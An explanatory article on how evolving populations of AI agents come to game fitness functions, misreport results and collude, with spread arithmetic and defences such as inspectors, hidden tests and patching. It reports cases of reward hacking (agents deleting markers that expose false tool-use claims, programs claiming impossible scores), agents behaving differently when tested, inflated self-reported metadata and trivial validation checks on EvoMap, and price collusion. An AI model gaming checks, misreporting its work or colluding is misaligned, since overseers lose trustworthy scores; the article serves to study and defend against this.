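# Collusion, misreporting and fitness gaming in evolving populations of agents

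## What is an evolutionary agent population, and what in it can be attacked?

An evolutionary agent population is a set of agents in which high scorers are copied with some variation and low scorers are removed. The agents may be neural networks that play a video game, programs that repair software, or language models that differ only in their written instructions. The population improves through repeated scoring, selection, copying and variation, so no designer has to work out a better agent by hand.

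An agent's fitness is the number that determines how many copies it leaves. Designers compute it from something they can measure, such as test results or wins, and hope that it tracks the system objective, which is what they want the population to achieve. Because selection depends only on fitness, an agent that exploits the scoring rule, supplies false information or coordinates with other agents can multiply without doing better work.

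### The selection loop

GEPA, a method for improving a language model's prompts (written instructions), is a compact example of the loop. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes one generation in four steps. GEPA picks a parent prompt and runs the model with it on a small batch of tasks. A second language model then reads the record of those runs, diagnoses the failures and edits the prompt. Finally, GEPA scores the edited prompt on a fixed set of tasks, adds it to the population and deletes any prompt that another one dominates. The parent is not always the highest-scoring prompt so far, because a search that always builds on the best prompt tends to get stuck, as *GEPA* (2025) explains.

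Other systems pass on something other than a prompt. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), a weak network copies the weights and training settings of a stronger one, then perturbs the settings and continues training. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), the inherited trait is code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues started from a single coding agent and let it and its descendants rewrite their own source code, while the language model stayed frozen. Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. Removal is less strict in this system, which discards only agents that fail to compile or can no longer edit code, and every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

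Variation in these systems is usually guided by evidence. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) gives the editing model failures from one agent or from several lineages at once. The evidence can also include details of the scoring, which then reach the step that writes the next agent. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), the model that proposes changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine reads the parent's log and the hidden-test results, and is instructed to keep its proposal general.

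An evolutionary loop can form without anyone setting it up on purpose. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models the deployed copies of a language model as a lineage in which rewards from human users determine which copies multiply.

### The replicator rule

A short formula describes what selection does to the make-up of a population. Let type *i* hold a share xᵢ of the population and have fitness fᵢ. Its share in the next generation is

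xᵢ′ = xᵢ · fᵢ / f̄, where f̄ = Σⱼ xⱼfⱼ is the mean fitness.

A type's share of the population grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below. If 5% of agents have fitness 1.2 and the rest have fitness 1.0, the mean is 1.01 and the first group's share rises to 5.9% in the next generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out the rule for two types and credits its continuous-time version, the replicator dynamics, to Taylor and Jonker (1978) and Zeeman (1979). *Weight of fitness deviation governs strict physical chaos in replicator dynamics* (2017) gives the rule for any number of types.

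The rule gives the average result of copying in proportion to fitness. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025), which breeds language models by mixing their weights, draws parents with probability pᵢ = fᵢ/Σₖfₖ. If all N places in the next generation were filled with exact copies of parents drawn this way, a type with N·xᵢ members, each of fitness fᵢ, would on average take a fraction N·xᵢ·fᵢ/(N·f̄) of the places, which is the formula above.

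Real populations depart from this rule in several ways. The rule assumes a large population and introduces no new types, so it leaves out luck and mutation. Its exact form also matters. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) compares three generation-by-generation models that share one continuous limit and finds that they behave very differently even in simple games. Many systems also favor high scorers more than in proportion to their scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine weights a parent with score s and c existing children by σ(10(s − 0.5))/(1 + c), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. With equal numbers of children, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks has about ten times the weight of one that solves 20%. A spurious gain from 20% to 25% would raise an agent's weight by about 60%.

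### Objective, fitness and utility

Many agents also learn during their lifetime, which introduces a third quantity, the utility function. This function turns an agent's results into the payoff it is trained or selected on. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, called the system objective the "world utility" and asked how to choose agents' private utilities so that pursuing them also raises the world utility. Their standard example of failure is the tragedy of the commons, where each agent does well by its own measure while the system as a whole does badly.

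A population that learned to play capture the flag illustrates all three quantities. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents together. The objective was skilled play with any teammates on any map, and fitness came from winning. But winning provides only one bit of information per five-minute game, and agents trained on that signal alone learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own internal reward, a weighting of events such as capturing a flag, and let the weights evolve. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to maximise its internal reward, while an outer loop replaced weak agents with mutated versions of better ones.

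*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises the agent's fitness. The reward function need not resemble the fitness function. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) describes earlier work in which Singh and colleagues searched over reward functions and found useful ones that differed from what the fitness function would suggest.

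The evolutionary loop tends to correct a bad internal reward, because an agent that collects reward without winning leaves few copies and drops out of the population. But no step of the loop corrects a bad fitness function, since every step takes that function as given.

### Where fitness comes from

Fitness can come from an external test, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding, and hence a better ability to self-modify. An attacker could alter the tasks, the expected answers or the program that counts the passes, and an agent that can edit files might also be able to change the test code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studies a poisoned benchmark as a way to steer the evolution of such coding agents.

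Scoring agents by match results requires no answer key. Skill in the capture-the-flag population was estimated with Elo scores, a chess rating that rises with each win, and by more when the opponent is strong. These scores can be manipulated through a player's effort, since an agent can lose deliberately, and through the choice of who plays whom. Jaderberg and colleagues matched players of similar skill, which makes results informative but also means that an agent's rating affects which opponents it faces.

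When a task has neither a correct answer nor a winner, the agents may rate one another. In *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (2025), two language models respond to the same instruction and the remaining models judge the responses, with judges of higher reputation given more weight. The system trains all the models on the resulting preferences instead of copying the winners, but peer ratings could serve equally well as fitness. An attacker could give false judgements, or first build up its reputation so that its later judgements count for more.

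Self-reported results are the easiest source to use and the most exposed to attack, because an attacker only has to report a different number. *Behind EvoMap* (2026) found a working agent network whose ranking score relies on self-reported data that the central hub cannot fully verify.

### Three kinds of attack

Gaming means raising fitness without advancing the system objective. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safety filter that slows an agent down and blocks some high-scoring outputs. A variant without the filter scores better, so it spreads through selection.

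Misreporting means supplying false information, about oneself or others, to the process that computes fitness. Collusion is coordination by a group of agents that raises the group's scores at the expense of the system objective. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, cite a recent case of each. In a bidding arena that Ying and colleagues built, agents came to misrepresent their capabilities, which won them more contracts. In a market that Tian studied, two agents used strategic guidance from a shared optimiser to coordinate their prices. Each of Ying's agents rewrote its own instructions, without selection across a population, so the case shows that misreporting can benefit an agent but not that it spreads by copying.

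Collusion, misreporting and fitness gaming can overlap. A group of agents that agrees to praise its own members is both colluding and misreporting, and if the praise counts as fitness, the group is also gaming fitness.

### What a threat model must specify

Testing whether a population resists manipulation requires specifying what the attackers have and what they can do. Lin and colleagues sort attackers by the channel they control: the user interface, outside data that agents retrieve, the evaluation signal, the supply chain of models and tools, or peer agents. The evaluation signal and peer agents affect fitness most directly. For these two channels, a threat model must specify what share of the population is adversarial, how the system counts identities, what attackers know, and whether they can communicate.

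The adversarial share, written γ, is the fraction of agents, identities or voting weight that does not follow the honest rule. It is constant in a fixed committee but changes under selection. If attackers have r times the fitness of honest agents, the replicator rule multiplies the odds γ/(1 − γ) by r in every generation. Attackers who start at 5% of the population with a 20% fitness advantage (r = 1.2) pass one third in generation 13 and one half in generation 17. A defence that tolerates any share up to one third would therefore work for twelve generations, unless it also removed the advantage.

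Lin and colleagues argue that there is a tipping point below which adversarial variants stay contained, but whether one exists depends on the attack. Under the replicator rule, a variant with a constant fitness advantage, however slight, eventually takes over, so there is no tipping point. A tipping point requires an attack that lowers a variant's fitness while it is rare and benefits it more as it becomes common. Collusion plausibly fits, since a colluder without partners gains nothing.

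Identities are often easy to create, so the adversarial share of a population depends on whether we count identities or participants. Suppose a population has 20 identities, and an adversarial participant controls five of them while fifteen other participants control one each. The adversarial share is 25% by identity but about 6% by participant, so a defence that tolerates 10% is sufficient only if that limit refers to participants. Security researchers call the false identities Sybils. They are harder to spot in an evolving population because agents are normally copied. A cluster of clones, agents that behave the same or nearly the same, may be one participant's fake accounts or the offspring of a good agent.

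Lin and colleagues assume that attackers can observe an agent's outputs and perhaps know its general design, but do not know its weights. For attacks on fitness, it matters more whether the attacker knows the scoring formula, the test items and the identity of the judges. The attacker does not need to stay involved, because an agent that survives selection on one manipulated score can leave descendants.

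Agents may communicate through direct messages, shared memory or an outside channel that the designer cannot see. Cutting these channels does not rule out coordinated behaviour, because agents with a common parent may act alike without communicating.

### Selection without intent

Selection can produce the same outcome as a deliberate attack without anyone in the system planning it. Pilgrim and colleagues demonstrated this in October 2026. They wanted a concrete case because earlier warnings that AI systems would evolve harmful traits, and the replies to those warnings, had been largely abstract.

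Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents received the same arithmetic problem, a difference between two products of five-digit numbers. They all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes each task, which was also the only heritable trait. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer, and went bankrupt when their balance fell below zero. Each replacement got a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did the rewriting, with instructions to vary the prompt but no stated goal.

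Two markets charged agents for different things. The accuracy market fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer and charged nothing for length. The token market charged one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote and nothing for errors. Nobody told the agents the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no feedback or memory.

At these prices, an agent broke even at 80% accuracy in the first market and at 100 tokens per answer in the second. The starting populations had 37% accuracy and used about 310 tokens per answer, so the average agent lost a little over 200 units a round in either market.

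The researchers also ran a neutral control, because repeatedly rewriting a prompt might change behaviour even without selection. For instance, the model might tend to add advice about careful work. The control had no money. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents, a turnover at least as high as the average in either market. Each condition had ten runs.

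| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The changes in accuracy and token use were statistically significant in both markets after correction for multiple tests. The control's changes were not (p = 0.117 for accuracy and 0.129 for tokens), but its accuracy rose considerably, from 38% to 67%, and Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out a bias in the rewriting. Such a bias would weaken the result for the accuracy market, where some of the improvement may have come from the rewriting itself. That market's final accuracy was still higher than the control's (p = 0.041), though its token use was not significantly higher. The bias would strengthen the result for the token market, where accuracy fell to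 10% in the final round, compared with 67% in the control (p = 0.005), even though any bias in the rewriting would have pushed accuracy up.

Accuracy fell because it depended on how much the agents wrote. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens written and accuracy was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the control, so selection did not create it. The model multiplies large numbers better when it writes out its working. Prompts that suppressed the working saved money, and errors carried no penalty. By the last rounds, the token market contained prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" and "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation". In eight of the token market's ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent, which never happened in the control.

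Pilgrim and colleagues attribute this to selection on one trait, which also changed a correlated trait, as breeding animals for one characteristic often changes another. It looks like reward hacking, where an agent obtains a specified reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to encourage. They argue against calling it that because they specified no reward function for the agents, and because agents that know neither the payment rule nor their own results cannot exploit them.

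The argument holds for the individual agents but not for the system as a whole. The payment and bankruptcy rules determined which agents left copies, so they were effectively a fitness function, and the researchers compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. If the operator of such a market wanted correct answers, the population raised its fitness without advancing that objective, which is gaming as defined above. Because the optimisation happened in the population, a search for bad intent in any single agent would have found none.

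It is less certain how widely the finding applies. The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers tuned several settings in a pilot. No condition charged for both errors and tokens, as a customer who checked the answers would in effect do. The researchers expect the danger to be greatest where answers can't be checked or nobody checks them. They also kept the agents from communicating to isolate selection, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when agents can make claims about themselves or strike deals.

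## How does an exploit of the fitness function spread through a population?

An exploit of the fitness function, such as returning an answer in a form that the scoring program misreads, can spread without collusion. One agent finds the flaw by chance, its high score leads to more copies of it, and those copies inherit the behaviour.

### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose 1 agent in 100 holds an exploit and leaves 50% more copies than the others. The odds of exploiters to honest agents start at 1 to 99. Under the replicator rule, each generation multiplies those odds by r = 1.5, so after t generations the exploiters' share is

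xₜ = 1.5ᵗ / (1.5ᵗ + 99).

| Generation | Share of exploiters | Average fitness (honest agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.01 |
| 5 | 7.1% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 36.8% | 1.18 |
| 12 | 56.7% | 1.28 |
| 17 | 90.9% | 1.45 |
| 23 | 99.1% | 1.50 |

Agents using the exploit become a majority in generation 12. In generation 5, a designer who reads the code of ten randomly chosen agents still has about an even chance of finding no exploiter. By generation 12, average fitness has risen by 28%, so a designer who watches only the scores would see steady progress. But if the exploiters do no useful work, the population's useful output has fallen by more than half.

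An exploit that starts at share x of the population needs ln((1 − x)/x) / ln r generations to reach half, where r is the number of copies an agent with the exploit leaves for each copy left by an agent without it. The starting share matters less than the size of the advantage. At r = 1.5, an exploit takes 12 generations to reach half from a share of 1%, and 23 from a share of 1 in 10,000. If the exploit is worth only 5% more copies (r = 1.05), it takes 95 generations to get from 1% to half.

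An exploit can die out by chance while it is rare. If the number of copies each exploiter leaves follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5, a lineage that starts from a single exploiter dies out about 42% of the time. Chance extinction is weak protection, because another agent can find the same flaw later.

An exploit spreads even faster when selection favours top scorers more than in proportion to their scores. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which language-model agents write and improve algorithms. Vesper keeps five subpopulations, called islands, of at most five programs each, and draws 70% of parents from the top fifth of scorers. On a full island the top fifth is one program, so an exploit with the best score there would immediately produce about 70% of the island's next candidates.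 Vesper also periodically copies top scorers to neighbouring islands.

### Why selection makes a flaw worse

A population tries many variants, so it is more likely than a single agent to find a rare flaw in the fitness function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, can generate tens of thousands of programs in one run. If each program independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a particular exploit, a run of 30,000 programs would have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

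Agents whose scores come out too high then leave more copies than agents whose scores come out too low, so errors in the agents' favour collect at the top of the ranking. An exploit also varies like any other trait, and later generations can refine it to raise their scores further. As honest lineages disappear, the designer has fewer of them from which to rebuild the population once the flaw is discovered.

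According to Lin and colleagues, an exploit in an evolving system lasts across generations and compounds, whereas in a static agent it has one effect and a reset clears it.

### Early cases in digital evolution

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated robots met this problem long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolution producing results that researchers had not expected. In one group of accounts, the fitness function was misspecified. It was a simple measure that seemed to capture the goal, but evolution maximised it in some other way. In another group, evolution exploited previously unknown bugs. Most results of this kind had gone unpublished because researchers treated them as faults to fix. The collection shows that exploits occur in many kinds of systems, but it can't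 be used to estimate how often they occur, because the organisers picked the best of 90 submissions.

Lab News' *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* describes an experiment in which researchers looked for ways a simulated robot could walk with as little foot contact as possible. They assumed that zero contact was impossible, but evolution produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This is a real solution if the designer wanted a robot that could walk with damaged feet, but it games the fitness function if the designer wanted a robot that would step lightly.

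In the other case, Charles Ofria worked with small self-copying programs that gained fitness by performing logic operations. To see what evolution does when organisms cannot improve, he tested each new program before releasing it and deleted any that had gained an ability. The programs that got through did not use their abilities during the test but used them after release, which the article calls "playing dumb". Ofria's test had selected for programs that had an ability but did not show it when tested. Any defence that screens agents before they reproduce runs the same risk.

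### Cases with language models

When a language model writes the variants, exploits can be more inventive. AlphaEvolve's users supply a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify. Bäuerle and colleagues, who work on AlphaEvolve, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments over three months and found that reward hacking was a frequent failure. Locking the evaluation function did not prevent it, because a program can still change what it passes to that function. In one case, a program redefined a basic property that the scoring relied on. One participant reported that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The study draws on interviews, messages and logs and gives no count of hacks, so it shows that the problem recurred but not how common it was.

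Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-rewriting coding agents, to reduce how often agents falsely claim to have used a tool, such as a unit test. The Decoder reports that the system developed markers to expose such claims, but in some cases removed the markers instead of fixing the problem. According to Mindplex's *The AI That Rewrites Its Own Soul*, one agent got a perfect score this way, and a closer look at its code revealed the trick. An agent that made an honest attempt scored lower, at 1.67. Selection on that score would have given the cheating agent more descendants than the honest one. The case shows the fitness advantage that lets an exploit start to spread, but it doesn't show the exploit spreading through a population.

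Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied what happens when the scoring rule is a regulation. They built 72 simulated environments, 32 of them from real regulations whose loopholes authorities later closed. For those 32, they restored the old rules, rewarded a model for good outcomes under them, and counted how many of the later amendments matched a loophole the model found. Their main method, reinforcement learning, adjusts a single model's weights according to reward. It found loopholes matching 61% of the amendments, compared with 53% for EvoPrompt, a population method that combines and mutates written strategies.

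Sampling the same number of strategies in one pass, without selection, recovered 54% of the amendments. Selection therefore found no more loopholes in total than sampling, but it found them sooner. The first strategy it discovered already matched 43% of the amendments, compared with 34% for sampling. This suggests that a population adds danger more by multiplying exploits than by discovering them.

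### Critiquing the task before the run

A flaw in the fitness function is easiest to fix before evolution starts. AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent, a language model that checks the experiment's set-up for known patterns of reward hacking. Users can also run a short test in a sandbox before starting a search that may last several days.

Bäuerle and colleagues report that the critique agent caught common problems, but hacks still often emerged during the run. The agent works from a list of patterns developers had already seen, so a new kind of exploit can get past it. The researchers describe their tools as first attempts with limited evidence of effectiveness, and they did not compare runs with and without the critique.

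A false alarm at this stage does little harm if the user only rereads a sound evaluation function, but more if the user tightens the function so much that the search stalls. A strict score is harder to game, but it is also harder for the search to improve. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible, and AlphaEvolve made no progress because partial solutions earned nothing. Credit for slicing most of the edges would have guided the search, but the mathematician warned that the 99% case is very different from the 100% case. The development team suggested partial credit with a heavy penalty for each missed edge.

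### Hidden tests

Designers can also hide some tests from the agents and from the step that writes new agents. Zhang and colleagues saw hacking more often when they did not hide the functions that checked for false claims about tool use, which suggests that hiding them reduces hacking but does not eliminate it.

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared three program-evolving systems on a maritime game of capture the flag. Candidates faced five known opponents during evolution, and the researchers kept five others for measurement only. Programs from ShinkaEvolve won 78.0% of games against the known opponents but 34.2% against the unseen ones. Programs from FAMOU, the researchers' own system, won 74.3% and 61.7%, so ShinkaEvolve would have looked better if the researchers had tested only against the known opponents.

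A hidden test stays informative only while its results don't affect which agents reproduce. If they do, selection will gradually fit the population to the test, even if no agent ever reads a question. Hidden tests also can't reveal a flaw they share with the visible tests, such as a faulty scoring program that agents can exploit in both. An agent that behaves differently when tested, as Ofria's organisms did, can also pass a hidden test.

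False alarms come mostly from chance. If a program wins half its games, its measured win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points over 100 games and 13 over 15 games. A designer who removed agents for a ten-point drop on the 15-game test would often remove sound ones. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.11) between scores from three games per opponent and scores from 20 to 40 games. Longer tests fix this but are slow, and a full check against ten opponents took them about ten hours.

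### Inspecting each candidate

Vesper adds an inspector, a separate language-model agent, to the loop. After the evaluator scores a candidate, the inspector reads the code and decides whether it addresses the problem or exploits the evaluation. If the inspector flags a candidate, Vesper bars it from becoming a parent.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on the problem of placing 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. Each condition had two runs and a fixed budget of 40 million tokens. In half the conditions, agents could look up a record of earlier attempts.

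| Model writing the programs | Record of attempts | Inspection | Candidates | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | No | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
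| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Without inspection, the stronger model's programs reached raw scores above 10 billion. These scores are impossible because the sum of the radii cannot exceed 2.88. The circles have a total area of at most 1, so πΣr² ≤ 1, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (Σr)² ≤ 26Σr² ≤ 26/π. For the uninspected runs, the researchers discarded every score above 3 before reporting the best one.

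The figures in Ishibashi and colleagues' paper do not support their conclusion that inspection improved the stronger model's results. Without the impossible scores, the uninspected runs matched one inspected condition and beat the other. Inspection also used part of the budget, leaving the stronger model with about a quarter fewer candidates. The inspector flagged nothing from the weaker model, which did worse with inspection than without.

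A search can still find good solutions after an exploit with an enormous score appears. In the uninspected runs, hacked programs remained eligible as parents, yet the search found excellent packings. Vesper draws 30% of its parents from lower scorers, which may have preserved lineages without the exploit. An agent that rewrites a hacked program may also remove the exploit.

A simple cap on scores worked here because the problem has a known upper limit. Many tasks have no such limit, and even here a program that falsely claimed 2.7 would have passed the filter. An inspector could in principle catch such a case, but this one's reliability is unknown because the researchers didn't measure its misses or false alarms.

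The spread calculation shows how good an inspector has to be. If it bars a fraction d of exploiters and wrongly bars a fraction f of honest agents, the odds of exploiters to honest agents change in each generation by a factor of

r(1 − d) / (1 − f).

With r = 1.5 and no false alarms, the exploit becomes rarer only if the inspector catches more than a third of exploiters. With 10% false alarms, it must catch more than 40%. When Liu and colleagues asked a model to critique its own strategies, it flagged 37% of the loopholes on average. With that detection rate and no false alarms, an exploit with r = 1.5 would barely shrink, while one with r = 1.6 would still spread.

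This calculation is optimistic because it treats each miss as independent. Copies share code, so an inspector that misses a parent will probably miss its offspring too. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 carries a form of the exploit that the inspector never recognises. That form keeps its full advantage and spreads to more than half the population in 18 generations. Liu and colleagues found systematic gaps of this kind in self-critique, which worked well on strategies with explicit legal or ethical wording and poorly on ones that relied on procedural ambiguity.

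False alarms also remove useful variation, and unusual solutions probably trigger them most often. For example, a reviewer who had never seen a robot walk on its elbows might well have called that gait a cheat.

### Patching loopholes as they appear

Liu and colleagues also tested patching loopholes during the search. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, they added a written rule prohibiting the exploit, and strategies that broke any such rule earned nothing. They continued this for 100 rounds in five environments. Scores peaked early, but new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Many patches addressed the wording of an exploit but not its underlying mechanism. In the environments based on drug patents and credit cards, later strategies kept the same mechanism and adapted to the language of the patches.

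Heavier penalties did not solve the problem either. Multiplying the negative terms in the scoring rule by up to 20 delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed how many the model eventually found.

These long runs used reinforcement learning, and exploits found by population search may be easier to patch. In a separate test, strategies from each method competed for five rounds under a shared, growing set of patches. Many of EvoPrompt's strategies failed quickly, while those from reinforcement learning lasted longer. A language-model judge had rated EvoPrompt's strategies as less specific and less feasible, so they may simply have been weaker exploits.

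In an evolving population, a patch also arrives late. If the designer finds the flaw in generation 12, more than half the agents already carry the exploit, and any with a variant that the patch doesn't cover have a head start. Restoring an earlier population avoids this but loses the honest progress made since then. A patch that is too broad gives legitimate strategies a score of zero, which is patching's equivalent of a false alarm. Liu and colleagues did not report how often that happened.

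### Evaluators that evolve with the population

Instead of repairing a fixed test, a designer can let the test change along with the agents. FAMOU, the capture-the-flag system built by Li and colleagues, computes a candidate's fitness as

F(c) = Σᵢ wᵢ · m(c, oᵢ),

where m measures how well candidate c does against opponent oᵢ and wᵢ is that opponent's weight. When a new champion emerges, it joins the pool of opponents with a high weight. FAMOU also doubles the weight of the opponent that the champion handles worst and scales down the others. With five opponents at 0.2 each, the hardest one would rise to 0.4 and the others would fall to 0.15. A strategy that relies on one opponent's habits therefore earns less as the pool changes.

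Over three runs, FAMOU averaged 61.7% against unseen opponents, compared with 34.2% for the better of the two rival systems. Its strategy also placed first in the hardware round-robin of an outside competition and third in simulation. But the comparison with the rival systems equalized the number of iterations, not computing power, and FAMOU used more computing power for testing.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the changing opponents. Li and colleagues removed one mechanism at a time and ran each version once. Without new champions in the pool, a combined measure of wins and margins fell from 0.521 to 0.450, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.084). Without the longer tests that confirm champions, the measure fell to 0.385, below the 0.432 of a version with none of the added mechanisms. If repeated runs gave the same result, they would show that an evaluator that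 adapts to noisy scores can be worse than one that never adapts.

New opponents do not change the rules of the game, so an agent that exploits a bug in the simulator could beat them too and join the pool as a champion. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often come to share blind spots. A good strategy also loses fitness if it happens to do badly against one peculiar opponent whose weight has just doubled.

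In *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, Raj and Deb (2026) propose evolving a population of attacks on language models against a population of defences. The number of evaluations grows quickly if every attack must face every defence. Two populations of 100 would need 10,000 evaluations per generation, each with at least one call to a language model. Raj and Deb suggest testing against only a sample of opponents, and say it is not yet known whether the process stays stable when many separate lineages adapt at the same time.

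## What do agents gain by misreporting their own abilities and results?

When a score relies on self-reports, an agent can raise it by making false ones, without finding a bug in the scoring program. An early case comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb. Eurisko described each concept in labelled slots. The Worth slot held a number, up to 1,000, that rose when a concept proved valuable, and the My Creator slot recorded the person or heuristic that had produced it. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes a run in which a new heuristic looked for the concepts with the highest Worth and entered its own name as their creator. Its own Worth kept rising as a result, although it did nothing useful.

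The heuristic could do this because it had write access to the records that determined its credit. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* that he stored such records so that heuristics could later find patterns in them, for example in everything one heuristic had tried to produce. A false entry could therefore mislead the program's later learning as well as inflate a score.

### A ranking built on self-reports

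EvoMap is a network in which AI agents publish instructions for solving problems, called assets, that other agents can reuse and modify. Selection therefore acts on the assets rather than on whole agents. *Behind EvoMap* covers 47 days in February and March 2026 and about 1.6 million assets from 128,000 agents. Roughly half the assets were Genes, general guides to a type of task, and half were Capsules, concrete solutions.

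A central Hub ranks the assets by their Genetic Desirability Index (GDI):

GDI = 0.35·I + 0.30·U + 0.20·S + 0.15·F

Here I is an "intrinsic" score that stays the same after publication, U measures reuse by other agents, S reflects their votes, and F falls while an asset goes unused. An asset needs a GDI of 25 before other agents can find it, and its publisher earns 20 credits when it passes. Each reuse then pays the publisher 2 credits if the asset scores 21 to 40 and 5 credits if it scores 41 to 60.

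In practice, the intrinsic score dominates the ranking. Agents never reused 98% of the assets and never voted on 99% of them, and 73% were less than a month old, so the other three components hardly distinguish one asset from another. The researchers estimated the weights from the scores the Hub assigned and got 0.35 for the intrinsic component, as documented, and slightly less than the documented values for the rest.

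The intrinsic score averages six terms. The Hub computes one, the publisher's reputation, from how well the publisher's earlier assets worked for others, and the publisher supplies the other five. To test how much these five matter, the researchers registered new identities and published Capsules containing abstracts of academic papers instead of solutions. They varied only the metadata and repeated each setting 30 times.

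| Self-reported field | Term in the intrinsic score | GDI points lost at the worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| Files × lines changed (FL) | 1 − FL/1000, at least 0 | 4.2 |
| Number of trigger conditions (T) | T/5, at most 1 | 3.4 |
| Characters in the summary (ℓ) | ℓ/200, at most 1 | 3.0 |
| Successes in a row (S) | S/10, at most 1 | 2.7 |
| Confidence (C) | C, from 0 to 1 | 2.4 |

The Capsules scored 38.6 with the median metadata of existing assets, placing them at the 65th percentile of promoted Capsules (those visible to other agents). They scored 40.2 with the best metadata, reaching the 75th percentile, and 23.9 with the worst, below the 25 points EvoMap requires for promotion. The losses in the table add up to 15.7 points, close to the 16.3-point difference between the best and worst settings, so an agent can gain by exaggerating any one field alone.

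The measured losses are a better guide to what each field is worth than the published formula. The formula puts the best setting's intrinsic score at about 0.91, but the Hub returned 0.65.

The gain from 38.6 to 40.2 may understate the benefit of exaggerating. The 38.6 baseline uses median metadata as a stand-in for truthful reporting, and if agents already exaggerate, the median includes their exaggerations. The paper also gives two different medians for the number of successes in a row, 323 and 4. With a streak of 4, the Capsules scored 35.4, at the 47th percentile, so exaggerating every field would gain them 4.8 points instead of 1.6. With either median, Capsules with no working solution outscored a large share of the network.

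### How much EvoMap's agents misreport

It is harder to tell how often agents on the network falsify their metadata. The Hub doesn't require a full version history, so the researchers could not check most claims. Only six promoted Capsules matched the best setting in every field. Their average GDI was 43.5, at the 85th percentile, and other agents had used them three times on average, at the 99th percentile. Some of their claims may be true, since a genuine five-line fix to a single file would also earn the best value for edit size.

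The evidence about testing is more direct. Each Gene can list commands that check whether a solution works. The researchers first looked for commands that always succeed, such as one that just prints "ok". They then ran the remaining commands in an empty environment, because a check that passes with no solution present would pass whatever the solution did.

The paper found that 66.0% of Genes had no validation commands and another 18.2% had only trivial ones, which add up to its headline figure of 84%. At most the remaining 15.8% had genuine checks, because a command can fail in an empty environment and still be a poor test.

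The 84% is a share of Genes, although the paper's conclusion applies it to agents. A tenth of the agents accounted for 82% of promoted assets, so a few prolific publishers could be responsible for many of the empty checks. Omitting a check is also not a false report. The trivial commands come closer to misreporting, and they make up just over half of the cases where a Gene listed any commands. But a language model may write a placeholder test without trying to get past a filter.

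Some users describe deliberately farming credits. One recommended running two AIs, the first to claim tasks and generate solutions and the second to review and publish them. That strategy raises income by increasing the volume of published solutions and doesn't need false metadata.

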